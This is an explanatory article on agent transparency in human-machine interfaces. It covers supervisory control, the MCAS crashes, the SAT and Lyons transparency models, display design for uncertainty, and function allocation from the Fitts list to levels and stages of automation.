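# Agent Transparency Through the Human-Machine Interface: How It Depends on Domain and Function Allocation

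## What is agent transparency, and why is it delivered through an interface?

Agent transparency is the degree to which a person can see what an automated agent is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next. It is a topic in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Much of the evidence comes from cockpits, control rooms and military command posts, where someone oversees equipment that mostly runs itself. Designers usually deliver transparency through an interface, for example as a mark on a map, a line of text or a spoken message.

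*Automation*, the older term, means that a machine carries out a function that a person used to carry out, such as washing dishes. An *agent* senses its surroundings, decides and acts toward a goal with some independence, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it maps a room and steers round a chair. The two categories overlap. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) counts even a thermostat as a very simple agent, at the opposite end of a scale from machines that learn and whose behaviour nobody can directly predict. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, found that researchers use the two words interchangeably. The difference matters little, so "agent" can cover advanced automation as well as AI.

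The *human-machine interface* (HMI) is everything through which the person and the machine exchange information and commands. In a car, this includes the dashboard, warning chimes, pedals and steering wheel.

A person who starts a machine, watches it and steps in when necessary exercises *supervisory control*. Driving with cruise control is a simple example. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, identify the computer between the person and the process as the key feature of supervisory control. Sheridan, in a text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Most of these are hard to do without knowing what the computer is doing.

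The remaining terms describe the person. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined *situation awareness* (SA) in 1988 as having three levels, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses her definition. A driver on a motorway perceives brake lights ahead (level 1), understands that the traffic is bunching up (level 2) and expects the van in the next lane to cut in (level 3). *Mental workload* is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Drivers who turn the radio down before reversing into a tight space are managing their workload. *Appropriate reliance* means using an agent's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. For example, a driver might follow a navigation app around a traffic jam but ignore it when the suggested road is a flight of steps.

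### Seeing through and seeing into

Engineers use "transparency" in two nearly opposite senses. In remote control of robots, a system is transparent when the operator does not notice it. Delays are short, feedback is good, the display is immersive, and the operator seems to handle the distant object directly. Researchers call this *seeing-through*. Agent transparency means *seeing-into*, where the designer makes the machine visible so that the person can follow its workings. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) states the underlying principle that people should be able to observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects directly in the interface.

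Because these meanings clash, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) recommends calling seeing-into transparency "apparency", a term Sheridan and Verplank introduced in 1978. The term has not caught on, and the report itself mostly uses "seeing-into transparency".

Both approaches have their uses. Electronic stability control in cars corrects a skid silently, and Skraaning and colleagues see little technical reason to show the driver its workings. The Boeing 737 MAX is their example of silent automation going wrong. Boeing fitted the aircraft with larger engines, mounted further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier for pilots to pitch the nose up too steeply at takeoff and risk a stall. To make the new model fly like the old one, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down whenever a sensor reported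 too steep an angle. Boeing treated MCAS as a fail-safe background function. The cockpit gave pilots no way to infer that it had activated or what it was meant to achieve, and Boeing left it out of the flight crew operations manual and the transition training. On Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, faulty sensors activated MCAS. The crews fought a system they could neither see nor understand, and both aircraft crashed.

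Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that designers should always show everything. They expect a radical version of seeing-into to overload operators, and they wonder whether an invisible MCAS might have been safe if it had required consistent readings from several sensors. They leave open whether designers can use some general feature of a problem to decide which approach to take.

### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

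Companies often automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial process plants, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this arrangement works badly.

Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge reports that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Manual skill also decays with disuse. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, but after a long spell of monitoring, the same operator may mistime those actions and set the process oscillating. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get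 a feel for the process. A supervisor who must take over in an emergency doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

Checking the machine's decisions is harder still. When a computer weighs more factors, and faster, than a person can, the person cannot verify its decisions in real time. A supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it, so that the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control.

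More than thirty years later, Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) gave the problem its current name, the *automation conundrum*. As designers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable and robust, its operators lose situation awareness and become less likely to be able to take over when needed. The National Academies' report lists a related problem, the "lumberjack effect": more automation improves performance when everything works, but people come to depend on it, and performance may be worse when something fails. Greater reliability is still worthwhile, and aircraft accident rates fell as automation spread, but operators may be less able to catch the failures that remain.

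In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) accepted the symptoms but attributed them instead to missing feedback, with evidence from aviation. In 1985, the outer right engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In another incident, a three-engined aircraft was leaking fuel from one wing, and the autopilot kept the wings level without alerting the crew. They found out because the second officer remarked on an odd reading from a fuel tank.

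Norman then proposed a thought experiment in which the captain hands the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. To the captain, the flying is "automated" in both cases, but the first officer would probably mention that the plane needed more and more correction and wonder aloud why, while the autopilot would correct without comment. A third case supports the point without involving automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the landing. The captain had hardly ever answered callouts, so the first officer did not find the silence unusual.

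These cases are a good argument for better feedback, but Norman also saw a difficulty in them. The crews already had the information. An autopilot of that kind moves the real controls, so the control wheel had been turning slowly in front of the pilots all along, and nobody attended to it. Putting a fact somewhere in the cockpit is therefore not enough. Norman wanted continual, natural feedback, something like the chatter of a good crew, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. He regarded the usual substitute, an alarm on every instrument, as an example of how not to provide feedback.

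Bainbridge had been more pessimistic about displays. She argued that operators can be shown the target values the automation should meet, but will not watch the screen if the automation rarely fails. The National Academies raise the same objection to modern proposals, because greater transparency helps only once the person is paying attention to the system. This evidence suggests that transparency is a partial remedy. It can help a supervisor understand the situation faster and make better judgements, but something else has to make the supervisor look. Norman, writing much later about cars that need a driver ready to take over, repeated the warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because its supervisors become complacent.

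### Why the interface carries the burden

Even so, the interface is usually a supervisor's only access to the machine. People form a mental model of how a machine works and what state it is in, and Norman points out that they can build it only from the information that the machine, its surroundings and their instructions provide. Automation tends to reduce that information. Norman cites Zuboff's study of a modern paper mill, where operators had once walked the floor, smelling and hearing the process. They now sat above it in a soundproof, air-conditioned glass room, with meters and displays that did not give them the same information.

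The same agent can therefore be opaque or transparent depending on what its designers put on the screen. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), drew three versions of a radar display for a ship that avoids collisions by itself, each with more information than the last. The ship's planned turn is the same in all three, but each version gives the supervisor different grounds for accepting it.

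In much AI research, "transparency" instead means the study of a model's internal computations. A machine learning researcher may build a model simple enough to interpret, or take an opaque one and work out afterwards which inputs drove its output. Skraaning and colleagues note that both methods originally served AI developers rather than the people who use the finished system, although that has begun to change. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024), a survey of work on people and autonomous systems, distinguishes between the explainability of a model, the explanation and the interface. Suppose a ship's system has classified an object ahead as a fishing vessel. An engineer may be able to trace the classification to certain features of the camera image, and a sentence giving that reason would be an explanation. Neither helps the person supervising the ship until the display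 presents it in a form they can use, perhaps as a box around the object with a label and a collision risk beside it.

The National Academies distinguish the transparency of the display from the explainability of the system, and say that explanations can directly affect a decision when people have enough time to read and understand them. Pilots may not have that time in a cockpit emergency.

A display can only partly compensate for an agent that makes decisions in ways people can't follow. Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria they can understand and work at a pace they can follow, even where this is technically inefficient. For systems too complex to follow in full, Skraaning and colleagues suggest a more modest goal, a "translucent box" that gives operators a simplified but useful rationale.

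Disclosing more information also gives the person more to read. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that, in theory, the extra information could either raise mental workload or lower it by sparing the person the effort of guessing what the agent is doing. The effect probably depends on the person's task. Someone choosing between two routes in a navigation app wants to compare the reasons for each. Someone behind the wheel of a car that steers itself needs enough warning before it hands back control. A driver whose stability control has just corrected a skid needs no explanation.

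General schemes, the best known being the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, sort the information an agent could disclose, but they do not settle which items a particular person needs. To identify those, designers have to look at function allocation, the decision about which functions the human performs and which the machine performs. According to Van de Merwe and colleagues, the division of functions determines the person's tasks, and the tasks determine the information the person needs. They add that the domain shapes both what a display should show and how. If they are right, the domain and the function allocation determine the correct display, so designers must know both before choosing one. The claim would be doubtful if one well-made display worked equally well for people who approve an agent's plans, people who supervise it and people who only watch it, or if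 performance simply rose with the amount of information on the screen, whatever the job.

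## What should the interface disclose, how much, and in what form?

Bhaskara's review found two models of what an agent should disclose, both from US military research. One sorts the information by the kind of understanding it supports, and the other by subject.

### The SAT model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out the SAT model for the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities it took into account. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is. If a supply robot proposes a detour, a dashed line on the map would be level 1, a mark on the flooded direct road would be level 2, and an arrival time with a margin of error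 would be level 3.

The levels follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but they concern the agent rather than the whole scene. Chen and colleagues also drew on Rao and Georgeff's 1995 framework, which describes an agent by its beliefs (the information it holds about the world), desires (the goals it could pursue) and intentions (the goals it has committed to). They took the categories of purpose, process and performance from Lee's work on trust in automation. For example, the supervisor of an unmanned vehicle should know that the vehicle is looking for threats along a route (purpose), that its algorithm can identify them only within a certain distance (process), and that it is unreliable in some terrain (performance).

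A display can skip a level, even though the levels are numbered. In Endsley's theory, understanding builds on perception, and projection builds on understanding. Chen and colleagues say that transparency levels don't have to build on each other this way, and that someone under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its expected result. A later paper on the model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), calls the levels independent. The idea is plausible, but Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested it.

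Uncertainty is harder to assign to a single level. It belongs to level 3 in the model because predictions depend on things the agent cannot know for sure. But an agent can be just as unsure about the present, such as the exact position of an enemy, or about a fact it used in its reasoning. Two of the later experiments tested uncertainty as a separate condition.

Chen and colleagues want transparency to produce appropriate reliance, so they do not expect it to raise trust in every agent. If a display reveals that an agent is unreliable, people should trust it less and override it more often when it is wrong.

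The 2018 paper extended the model to agents that work as teammates. It added information about who is responsible for what and made transparency two-way, so the agent also receives the person's goals and reasoning. Suppose an agent builds a plan around three constraints, and its supervisor knows from an intelligence report that one no longer matters. If the display shows the constraints, the supervisor can tell the agent to ignore that one. The extended version, called Dynamic SAT, also links the levels to each other. In the paper's example, a vehicle can drive to a tree or a sign. Once it chooses the tree, different obstacles become relevant and it no longer predicts reaching the sign. If it then meets an obstruction, the prediction changes, and a failed prediction sends it back to planning. A display that updated the plan but kept the old reasons and forecasts would mislead the supervisor.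 Two-way transparency has so far been argued for but not tested, since the paper's experiments varied only what the agent disclosed to the person.

### The Lyons model

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, complained that researchers had reduced transparency to explaining odd behaviour or reporting reliability. He proposed a wider list, which includes four "models", or bodies of information, that describe the robot and its world.

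- **Intentional model:** what the robot is for and how it will generally behave towards people, including whether it can ever override an order.
- **Task model:** the steps of the job, the current goal, progress, capabilities and errors. A drone that hovers over one spot is behaving normally if it is checking a victim for signs of life. If it is supposed to be returning to base, something has gone wrong.
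- **Analytical model:** how the robot reaches its decisions. Someone who knows that the drone combines satellite images with ground sensors can take over navigation on learning that an enemy has compromised the sensors.
- **Environment model:** the robot's picture of terrain, weather, hostile activity and time limits. A drone may climb to avoid an attack, and its sensors may work less well from up there.

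Lyons added two models to cover the robot's information about the person. The *teamwork model* covers the division of labour and the robot's current level of autonomy. The *human state model* covers fatigue, stress and overload, as when a car detects a drowsy driver and sounds a warning. The person needs to see this information too, because a machine that takes over when it assesses someone as unfit should show that assessment.

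The two lists overlap. Most of the task model would fall under SAT level 1, and the analytical model under level 2. Lyons has no separate category for predicted outcomes, and SAT did not include the division of labour until 2018. The more practical difference is that Lyons suggests teaching the intentional and analytical models in training. Much of what he lists hardly changes during a mission. An operator who has learned which sensors the drone combines needs only a signal when one fails. The interface can then be simpler, but only if the training happens, which it did not with MCAS.

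Lyons also warns against relying on short studies in which novices encounter a robot for the first time. Novices lack a trained operator's background, so they may need more information on the screen or understand less of what it shows.

### From levels to icons

Neither model specifies what to draw. The Autonomous Squad Member, a project in the US Department of Defense's autonomy research programme, shows how designers got from a model to a display. The agent is a small robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad, and the researchers simulated both the robot and its surroundings. Soldiers who might come under fire cannot study a screen, so the designers wanted a display readable at a glance.

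*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes three versions of an interface. In the first, a status panel showed the condition of the robot's sensors, fuel and other resources on a green, yellow or red background. Icons on a map marked enemy or supporting fire, rough or easy terrain, and jammed or extended communications. The ring around an icon was red if the area would drain the robot's resources and green if it would not. A second panel showed the robot's expected losses in the same three colours. The ring or the panel's background became semi-transparent where the robot's estimate was uncertain.

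The second version puts the main points in one small module. One icon shows the robot's current goal or action, such as moving forward or taking cover (level 1). The next shows its top "motivator", the priority behind that action, such as saving time or conserving resources (level 2). A third shows the resource the robot predicts it will lose, with one red block beside it for a small loss, two for a moderate loss and three for a severe one (level 3). Solid blocks mark certain losses and faint blocks mark possible ones, so a battery icon with one solid and one faint block means the robot will lose one level of charge and may lose a second. On the map, an event whose exact location is unknown has a larger, fainter field around it. The rest of the screen shows location, current resources and the robot's understanding of what the squad is doing.

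This display is very compact, but Cha and colleagues point out that a single motivator icon does not show how the robot weighed one goal against another. They suggest letting people call up that information on request. The third version added a second row of icons showing the logic behind the goal, the motivator and the prediction.

The same research programme produced a very different display for IMPACT, an agent that plans how air, ground and sea vehicles should defend a military base. In the laboratory version, the operator had two minutes to choose between the agent's preferred plan and an alternative. The later of two designs has a map for each plan, a block of text and a chart that compares the plans on time, sensor coverage, fuel endurance and vehicle capability. The chart lists these factors from left to right in order of the weight the agent gives them. Each plan has a circle in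 every column, placed higher the better the plan does on that factor. A hollow circle marks an uncertain value. The text explains the uncertainty, for example that nobody knows how long a search will take and the agent has assumed it will be quick.

Both displays cover all three SAT levels and uncertainty, but one can be read at a glance while the other takes a minute or two. Neither would suit the other's user. The designers used the SAT model as a checklist and based most of the design on the user's job.

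### Why "high transparency" has no fixed meaning

Experimenters usually test transparency by showing different sets of information and calling them low, medium and high. Bhaskara compared five such studies. All five gave basic information at the low level and added the agent's reasoning at the medium level, but they differed at the high level. Mercado and colleagues added the agent's uncertainty, Selkowitz and colleagues an icon for the predicted outcome, and Stowers and colleagues each plan's projected success. Wright and colleagues used a bar graph of future resource use in one study. In another, they added the time at which the agent had received its information, so a report of dense fog also carried the note "Time of Report: 1 [h]". This gave more detail about the reasoning but no forecast, and Wright and colleagues themselves thought it confused people.

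This makes the results hard to combine. If people do better with high transparency in one study and worse in another, the cause might be the amount of information or the particular item disclosed. Bhaskara raises this problem for research on trust, citing two studies that appeared to disagree about the effect of uncertainty but had constructed their top transparency levels differently.

Studies that share the SAT model still classify information inconsistently. Mercado and colleagues' "SAT 1+2+3" condition included uncertainty, while Stowers and colleagues' condition of the same name left it out and a separate condition tested it. The squad-member project classified hazards on the map as reasoning in its first experiment and as basic information in its second. Even Chen and colleagues' original report lists an agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3.

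In the experiments, each level also includes everything in the level below it, so participants at the top level have more to read as well as a different kind of information. Since the levels are supposed to be independent, a better test would keep the amount of information roughly constant and compare, say, an action with its reason against an action with its forecast. In a study's abstract, "high transparency" is shorthand for a particular set of items, so it helps to check what was on the screen.

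### How much to show

Chen and colleagues thought designers could offset some of the extra reading by having the machine do calculations the person would otherwise do, such as working out the chance of success. This doesn't settle how much the interface should disclose.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, offer a mathematical answer. They treat an explanation as a compressed version of the full details and look for the compression that maximises

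I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z)

- **X** is the full detail that the agent works with.
- **Y** is the thing the person wants to predict.
- **Z** is the explanation, a simplified grouping of X.
- **I(Y; Z)** is the *informativeness* of the explanation: how much Z reveals about Y, in bits. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.
- **I(X; Z)** is the *complexity* of the explanation: how much of the original detail Z retains, also in bits.
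- **β** (beta) is the price of complexity. A higher value favours simpler explanations.

In an invented example, a patrol robot covers four zones. It always enters zone A, enters B on three days in four, enters C on one day in four and never enters D. Its supervisor has to predict whether it will enter a given zone today, and all four zones are equally likely to come up. X is the zone, Y is whether the robot enters it, and Z is the zone's colour on a map.

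With no colours, the supervisor faces an even chance, which is one bit of uncertainty. Colouring A and B green, and C and D red, leaves 0.54 bits of uncertainty, because the robot enters a green zone 87.5% of the time and a red zone 12.5% of the time. The two colours therefore supply 0.46 bits. Giving every zone its own colour supplies 0.59 bits but doubles the complexity.

| Map | Complexity, I(X; Z) | Informativeness, I(Y; Z) | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.2 | Score at β = 0.5 |
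|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour for all zones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Two colours: A and B, C and D | 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | **0.26** | −0.04 |
| Four colours | 2 | 0.59 | **0.39** | 0.19 | −0.41 |
| Two colours: A and D, B and C | 1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.50 |

When the penalty for complexity is small, the four-colour map is best. When the penalty is slightly larger, a two-colour map is better, and when it is very large, the best map has no colours. The last row shows that a display can be simple and still useless. It groups a zone the robot always enters with one it never enters, so the supervisor has two colours to read but learns nothing from them.

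Sanneman and colleagues then tested whether informativeness and complexity relate to people's understanding and workload. They explained *reward functions*, the scoring rules that determine what an agent tries to achieve. In one task, every square of a five-by-five grid had a value between −1 and +1, and participants saw a heat map that simplified these values into one to eight regions. To show their understanding, participants ranked features of the reward function by importance and drew the best path across the grid. They also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. In place of informativeness, the researchers measured *distortion*, the average squared error in predicting a square's value from the simplified map. To vary distortion separately from complexity, they included maps that grouped squares by an irrelevant feature, such as their column.

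Fifty-one people completed the grid task. On a grid with randomly placed values, distortion correlated strongly and negatively with understanding (−0.83 for ranking features and −0.68 for drawing paths), and complexity correlated positively with workload (0.53). On a grid where values decreased smoothly with distance from one square, the correlations with understanding were −0.97 and −0.63, and the correlation between complexity and workload was 0.23, which was not statistically significant. Complexity did predict workload when the researchers analysed both grids together.

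Results were weaker among the 47 people who completed a second task, in which value depended on colour. Distortion was still associated with poorer feature rankings (−0.47 and −0.40 for the two reward functions), but not significantly with how well people chose a path. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that this was because some people found the best path by guessing, and because people had to translate the heat map to a separate grid where they chose the path. If this separation weakened the results, two explanations with the same number of bits can differ in usefulness because of where they appear on the screen.

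The study is better evidence for the general trade-off than for a formula for designing displays. Participants had no time limit or other task, and the researchers knew the true reward function, which is often unknown for a real agent. The equation also leaves the designer the two hardest choices, defining Y and setting β. Y depends on what the person has to predict or judge, and β on how much capacity the person can spare, which is far less for a soldier under fire than for an analyst at a desk.

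The right amount of disclosure can also change from minute to minute. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) recommends matching disclosure to the user's current understanding, and notes that people who know a task well can often infer an agent's intent from its visible actions alone. For autonomous ships, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) proposes an "explanation manager" that estimates the remote operator's state and chooses whether to show an overview, a rationale, the uncertainty, the alternatives or an explanation for emergency takeover. This would help with overload, but a display that changes by itself is one more piece of automation for the operator to track.

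### Words, pictures and sound

Designers can present the same fact in several ways. Icons are quick to read. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) cites 1991 work on vehicle displays in which people responded to icons about three times as fast as to letters and numbers. But icons work only if their meaning is obvious, and reasons are harder to draw than objects. The IMPACT display used a sentence to explain that one vehicle was the fastest and another could avoid pedestrians.

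Graphics can sometimes show an agent's reasons without words. Chen and colleagues describe a design by Kilgore and Voshell for choosing between unmanned vehicles, in which a larger icon means the vehicle can reach the target sooner and a more solid icon means it has the right equipment. An operator who wonders why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle can see that its icon is large but faint. With the alternative, a menu of each vehicle's specifications, the operator has to remember one set of figures while opening the next.

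Sound is useful when the eyes are busy, and Cha and colleagues include dividing information between sight and hearing among their display principles. Tone also matters. Lyons cites a study in which people trusted an automated aid more, and performed better with it, when its messages were patient rather than impatient. This is slightly worrying, because the tone of a message does not indicate whether the advice is correct.

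Studies often vary both the form and the amount of information an interface discloses at the same time. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) varies them separately for robots that share control with a person. The robot infers the person's goal, and the interface conveys that guess by sight or by sound. A sparse version gives only the guess, while a rich version adds information about the robot's beliefs. The robot's controller is the same in every condition, so any difference between conditions must come from the interface.

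The right level of detail also depends on the audience. In the interview study *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), developers of systems made up of several cooperating language models wanted detailed access to the internals for themselves, but favoured simpler views for users, such as a chat between the agents or a diagram of the process.

Uncertainty is the hardest thing to display because people misread probabilities. A rise in reliability from 95% to 99% looks small, but it cuts the failure rate from one in twenty to one in a hundred. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which people betting on basketball games chose worse with numerical probabilities than with verbal descriptions. Presenting frequencies ("five times in a hundred") helped in some experiments but not in others.

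Pictures often convey uncertainty better than numerical probabilities. Finger and Bisantz asked people to decide whether a blurred icon was a skull and crossbones (hostile) or a dove (friendly). Cha and colleagues report that people did better when the display showed only the blurred icon than when it also gave a probability. In an air traffic study by Bass and colleagues, shading that showed the likely error in an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than a single probability from the automation. Adding the projected flight path did not make people significantly more accurate.

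People seem to sort uncertainty into a few categories instead of using a continuous scale, which is a reason to use crude codes like the squad member's solid and faint blocks. Richer codes can become unreadable. De Visser and colleagues combined five kinds of evidence about trust in one icon, and Chen and colleagues objected that users would have to memorise too many combinations and that some looked nearly identical.

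Visual codes aren't standardized either. A faint icon means "uncertain" on the squad member's display and "badly equipped" in Kilgore and Voshell's design. Someone who moved from one system to the other could easily misread it, so users need some training even in codes that look intuitive.

### Describing and prescribing

An explanation can also be *descriptive*, giving people information for making their own decision, or *prescriptive*, steering them towards a particular choice. A navigation app gives a descriptive explanation when it shows traffic on every road and a prescriptive one when it highlights a single route.

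Daronnat and colleagues compared descriptive and prescriptive explanations in an online game with 180 participants, in six groups of 30. Players defended cities by shooting down missiles, some of them heading for empty ground, while moving clouds hid part of the screen. An aiming agent could move the crosshair for them, but 20% of its decisions were wrong, and players could take over at any time. Each group saw one of six visual explanations, with one descriptive and one prescriptive design for each SAT level. Everyone played without help, with the agent alone, with the explanation alone and with both.

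The table shows how performance changed from the no-help condition when players had the explanation but not the aiming agent. Precision is the share of missiles hit that were real threats, and recall is the share of real threats that players hit. Both range from 0 to 1.

| Explanation | SAT level and type | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes marking threats and non-threats | 1, prescriptive | −0.01 | −0.01 |
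| Numbers giving the order of priority | 1, descriptive | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Squares that grow with the threat | 2, prescriptive | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| Lines showing missiles' paths | 2, descriptive | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Lines showing the agent's order of targets | 3, prescriptive | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Graph of the team's performance | 3, descriptive | +0.02 | 0.00 |

Daronnat and colleagues conclude that level 1 explanations improved performance and that descriptive explanations worked better than prescriptive ones. The priority numbers and the missile paths gave the largest gains in precision. Players' self-rated workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the explanations.

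The data don't fully support either conclusion. Each combination of level and type had only one design, so the effect of a good or bad drawing could be mistaken for an effect of its category. The two level 1 displays produced quite different results, and the performance graph barely helped even though it was descriptive. The categories are also debatable. The priority numbers count as descriptive, but they indicate which missile to shoot first, which sounds like a prescription. The missile paths count as level 2, but they show where each missile will land, which sounds like a prediction.

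The results for the lines showing the agent's order of targets are more informative, because their effect depended on who was aiming. When players aimed for themselves, the lines made them miss more threats, which is unsurprising, since the lines showed the plan of an agent that was not aiming. When the agent was switched on, players who saw the lines left it in control for longer than three of the other groups did, and reported more trust in it than the group with the threat shapes. It is unclear whether the extra reliance was warranted.

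## How are functions divided, and how does the division set what the operator must see?

A *function* is work that a system has to get done, whoever does it. For example, a controller, a pilot or a computer could keep two aircraft apart. In *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) describe allocating functions as the earliest possible design decision from a human factors point of view, because training, procedures and interface specifications all follow from it.

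### The Fitts list

Research on the subject began with air traffic control. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air navigation, and he and his nine co-authors wanted a general answer to the question of how to divide responsibility between "men and machines". Part of their answer was a list of 11 statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. In paraphrase:

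| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant parts when needed | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
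| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A controller uses abilities from the left-hand column when noticing that a pilot's reply sounds wrong and guessing why. Recalculating every aircraft's arrival time several times a minute belongs in the right-hand column.

Fitts and his co-authors qualified their list, which, read literally, assigns each function to whichever side does it better. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines would be built to do, and that designers should also consider cost, training, the upkeep of skills and the maintenance of equipment. They advised "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown. They argued that a controller who takes over must have understood the traffic for a short time before the emergency as well as at the moment it begins. They also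 expected pilots who leaned on the autopilot to lose some of their manual skill, and they wanted human tasks to be active ones. De Winter and Dodou point out that the Fitts report described these problems 32 years before Bainbridge made them famous.

Fitts came to dislike the list. In 1962 he wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list" and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

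Designers kept using the list anyway, and a 1997 review of practice, cited by de Winter and Dodou, found that it and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions. According to *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics*, most methods still start by comparing the capabilities of people and machines, and almost always consider them individually instead of as a team. The list appeals to designers because it is short and gives them an answer.

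Its left-hand column holds up less well now, though. Jordan objected in 1963 that comparing people with machines means describing people in machine terms, and that engineers can in principle build anything they can describe in those terms. Engineers who followed the method to its end would design people out of the system. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list includes human abilities, such as improvisation and judgement, that nobody can describe mechanically. In 2011 they could also argue that people in highly automated systems still perceived patterns, reasoned inductively and improvised. AI systems now do a good deal of all three, so the reply is weaker.

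The list was never enough for designing displays. Even if a computer is better at predicting conflicts between aircraft, designers still have to work out what the controller needs to see once the computer is predicting them.

### Levels and stages of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, treated the division of control between person and machine as a scale rather than as a choice between them. A teleoperator is a vehicle or mechanical arm that someone controls from a distance, and undersea work showed that the operator could share this control with a computer. With one experimental arm at MIT, an operator could write a short program for taking a nut off a bolt. The arm would grip the nut, give it half a turn and pull. If it met resistance, it would repeat the sequence, and once the nut came free, it would return control to the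 operator.

The scale has ten levels. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) gives a later version, roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
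| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

At levels 7, 8 and 9, the computer decides and acts, and the levels differ only in when it reports to the person. This part of the scale therefore measures disclosure, not the division of work. The lower levels do not specify what the computer must disclose. A system in which the computer acts on the person's approval is at level 5 whether the approval screen shows only a button or a detailed comparison of routes. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the published levels. They are useful for describing a system quickly, but too coarse for designing a screen.

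A single number also doesn't show how automation varies across a system's functions. In 1998, the National Research Council used one scale for acquiring information, another for selecting a decision, and a choice between manual and automatic for carrying it out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) introduced the four-stage model: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system has a profile of levels instead of a single one.

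Take a tool that warns an air traffic controller about conflicts, assembled from features that the National Research Council describes:

- **Acquiring information (high):** the tool gathers aircraft positions from several sensors, checks them against each other and greys out aircraft that don't matter at the moment.
- **Analysing it (high):** it turns position, heading and speed into the time left before two aircraft meet, and ranks the conflicts by urgency.
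- **Selecting a decision (medium):** it suggests one instruction, such as a turn.
- **Carrying out the action (low):** the controller speaks the instruction over the radio. If the controller could send it with a single keypress instead, this stage would become more automated and the other three would stay as they are.

The controller has something different to check at each stage. Greyed-out aircraft are still on the screen, so the controller can spot one that the filter should have kept. If the filter removed them, the controller would need some sign that aircraft were missing. An estimate of the time left is of little use unless the controller can see how good the radar data are. To judge a suggested turn, the controller needs at least a picture of the conflict it resolves. If the tool sends the instruction itself, the controller needs confirmation that the pilot has received it and can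 comply. A radio conversation would have supplied that confirmation without a display.

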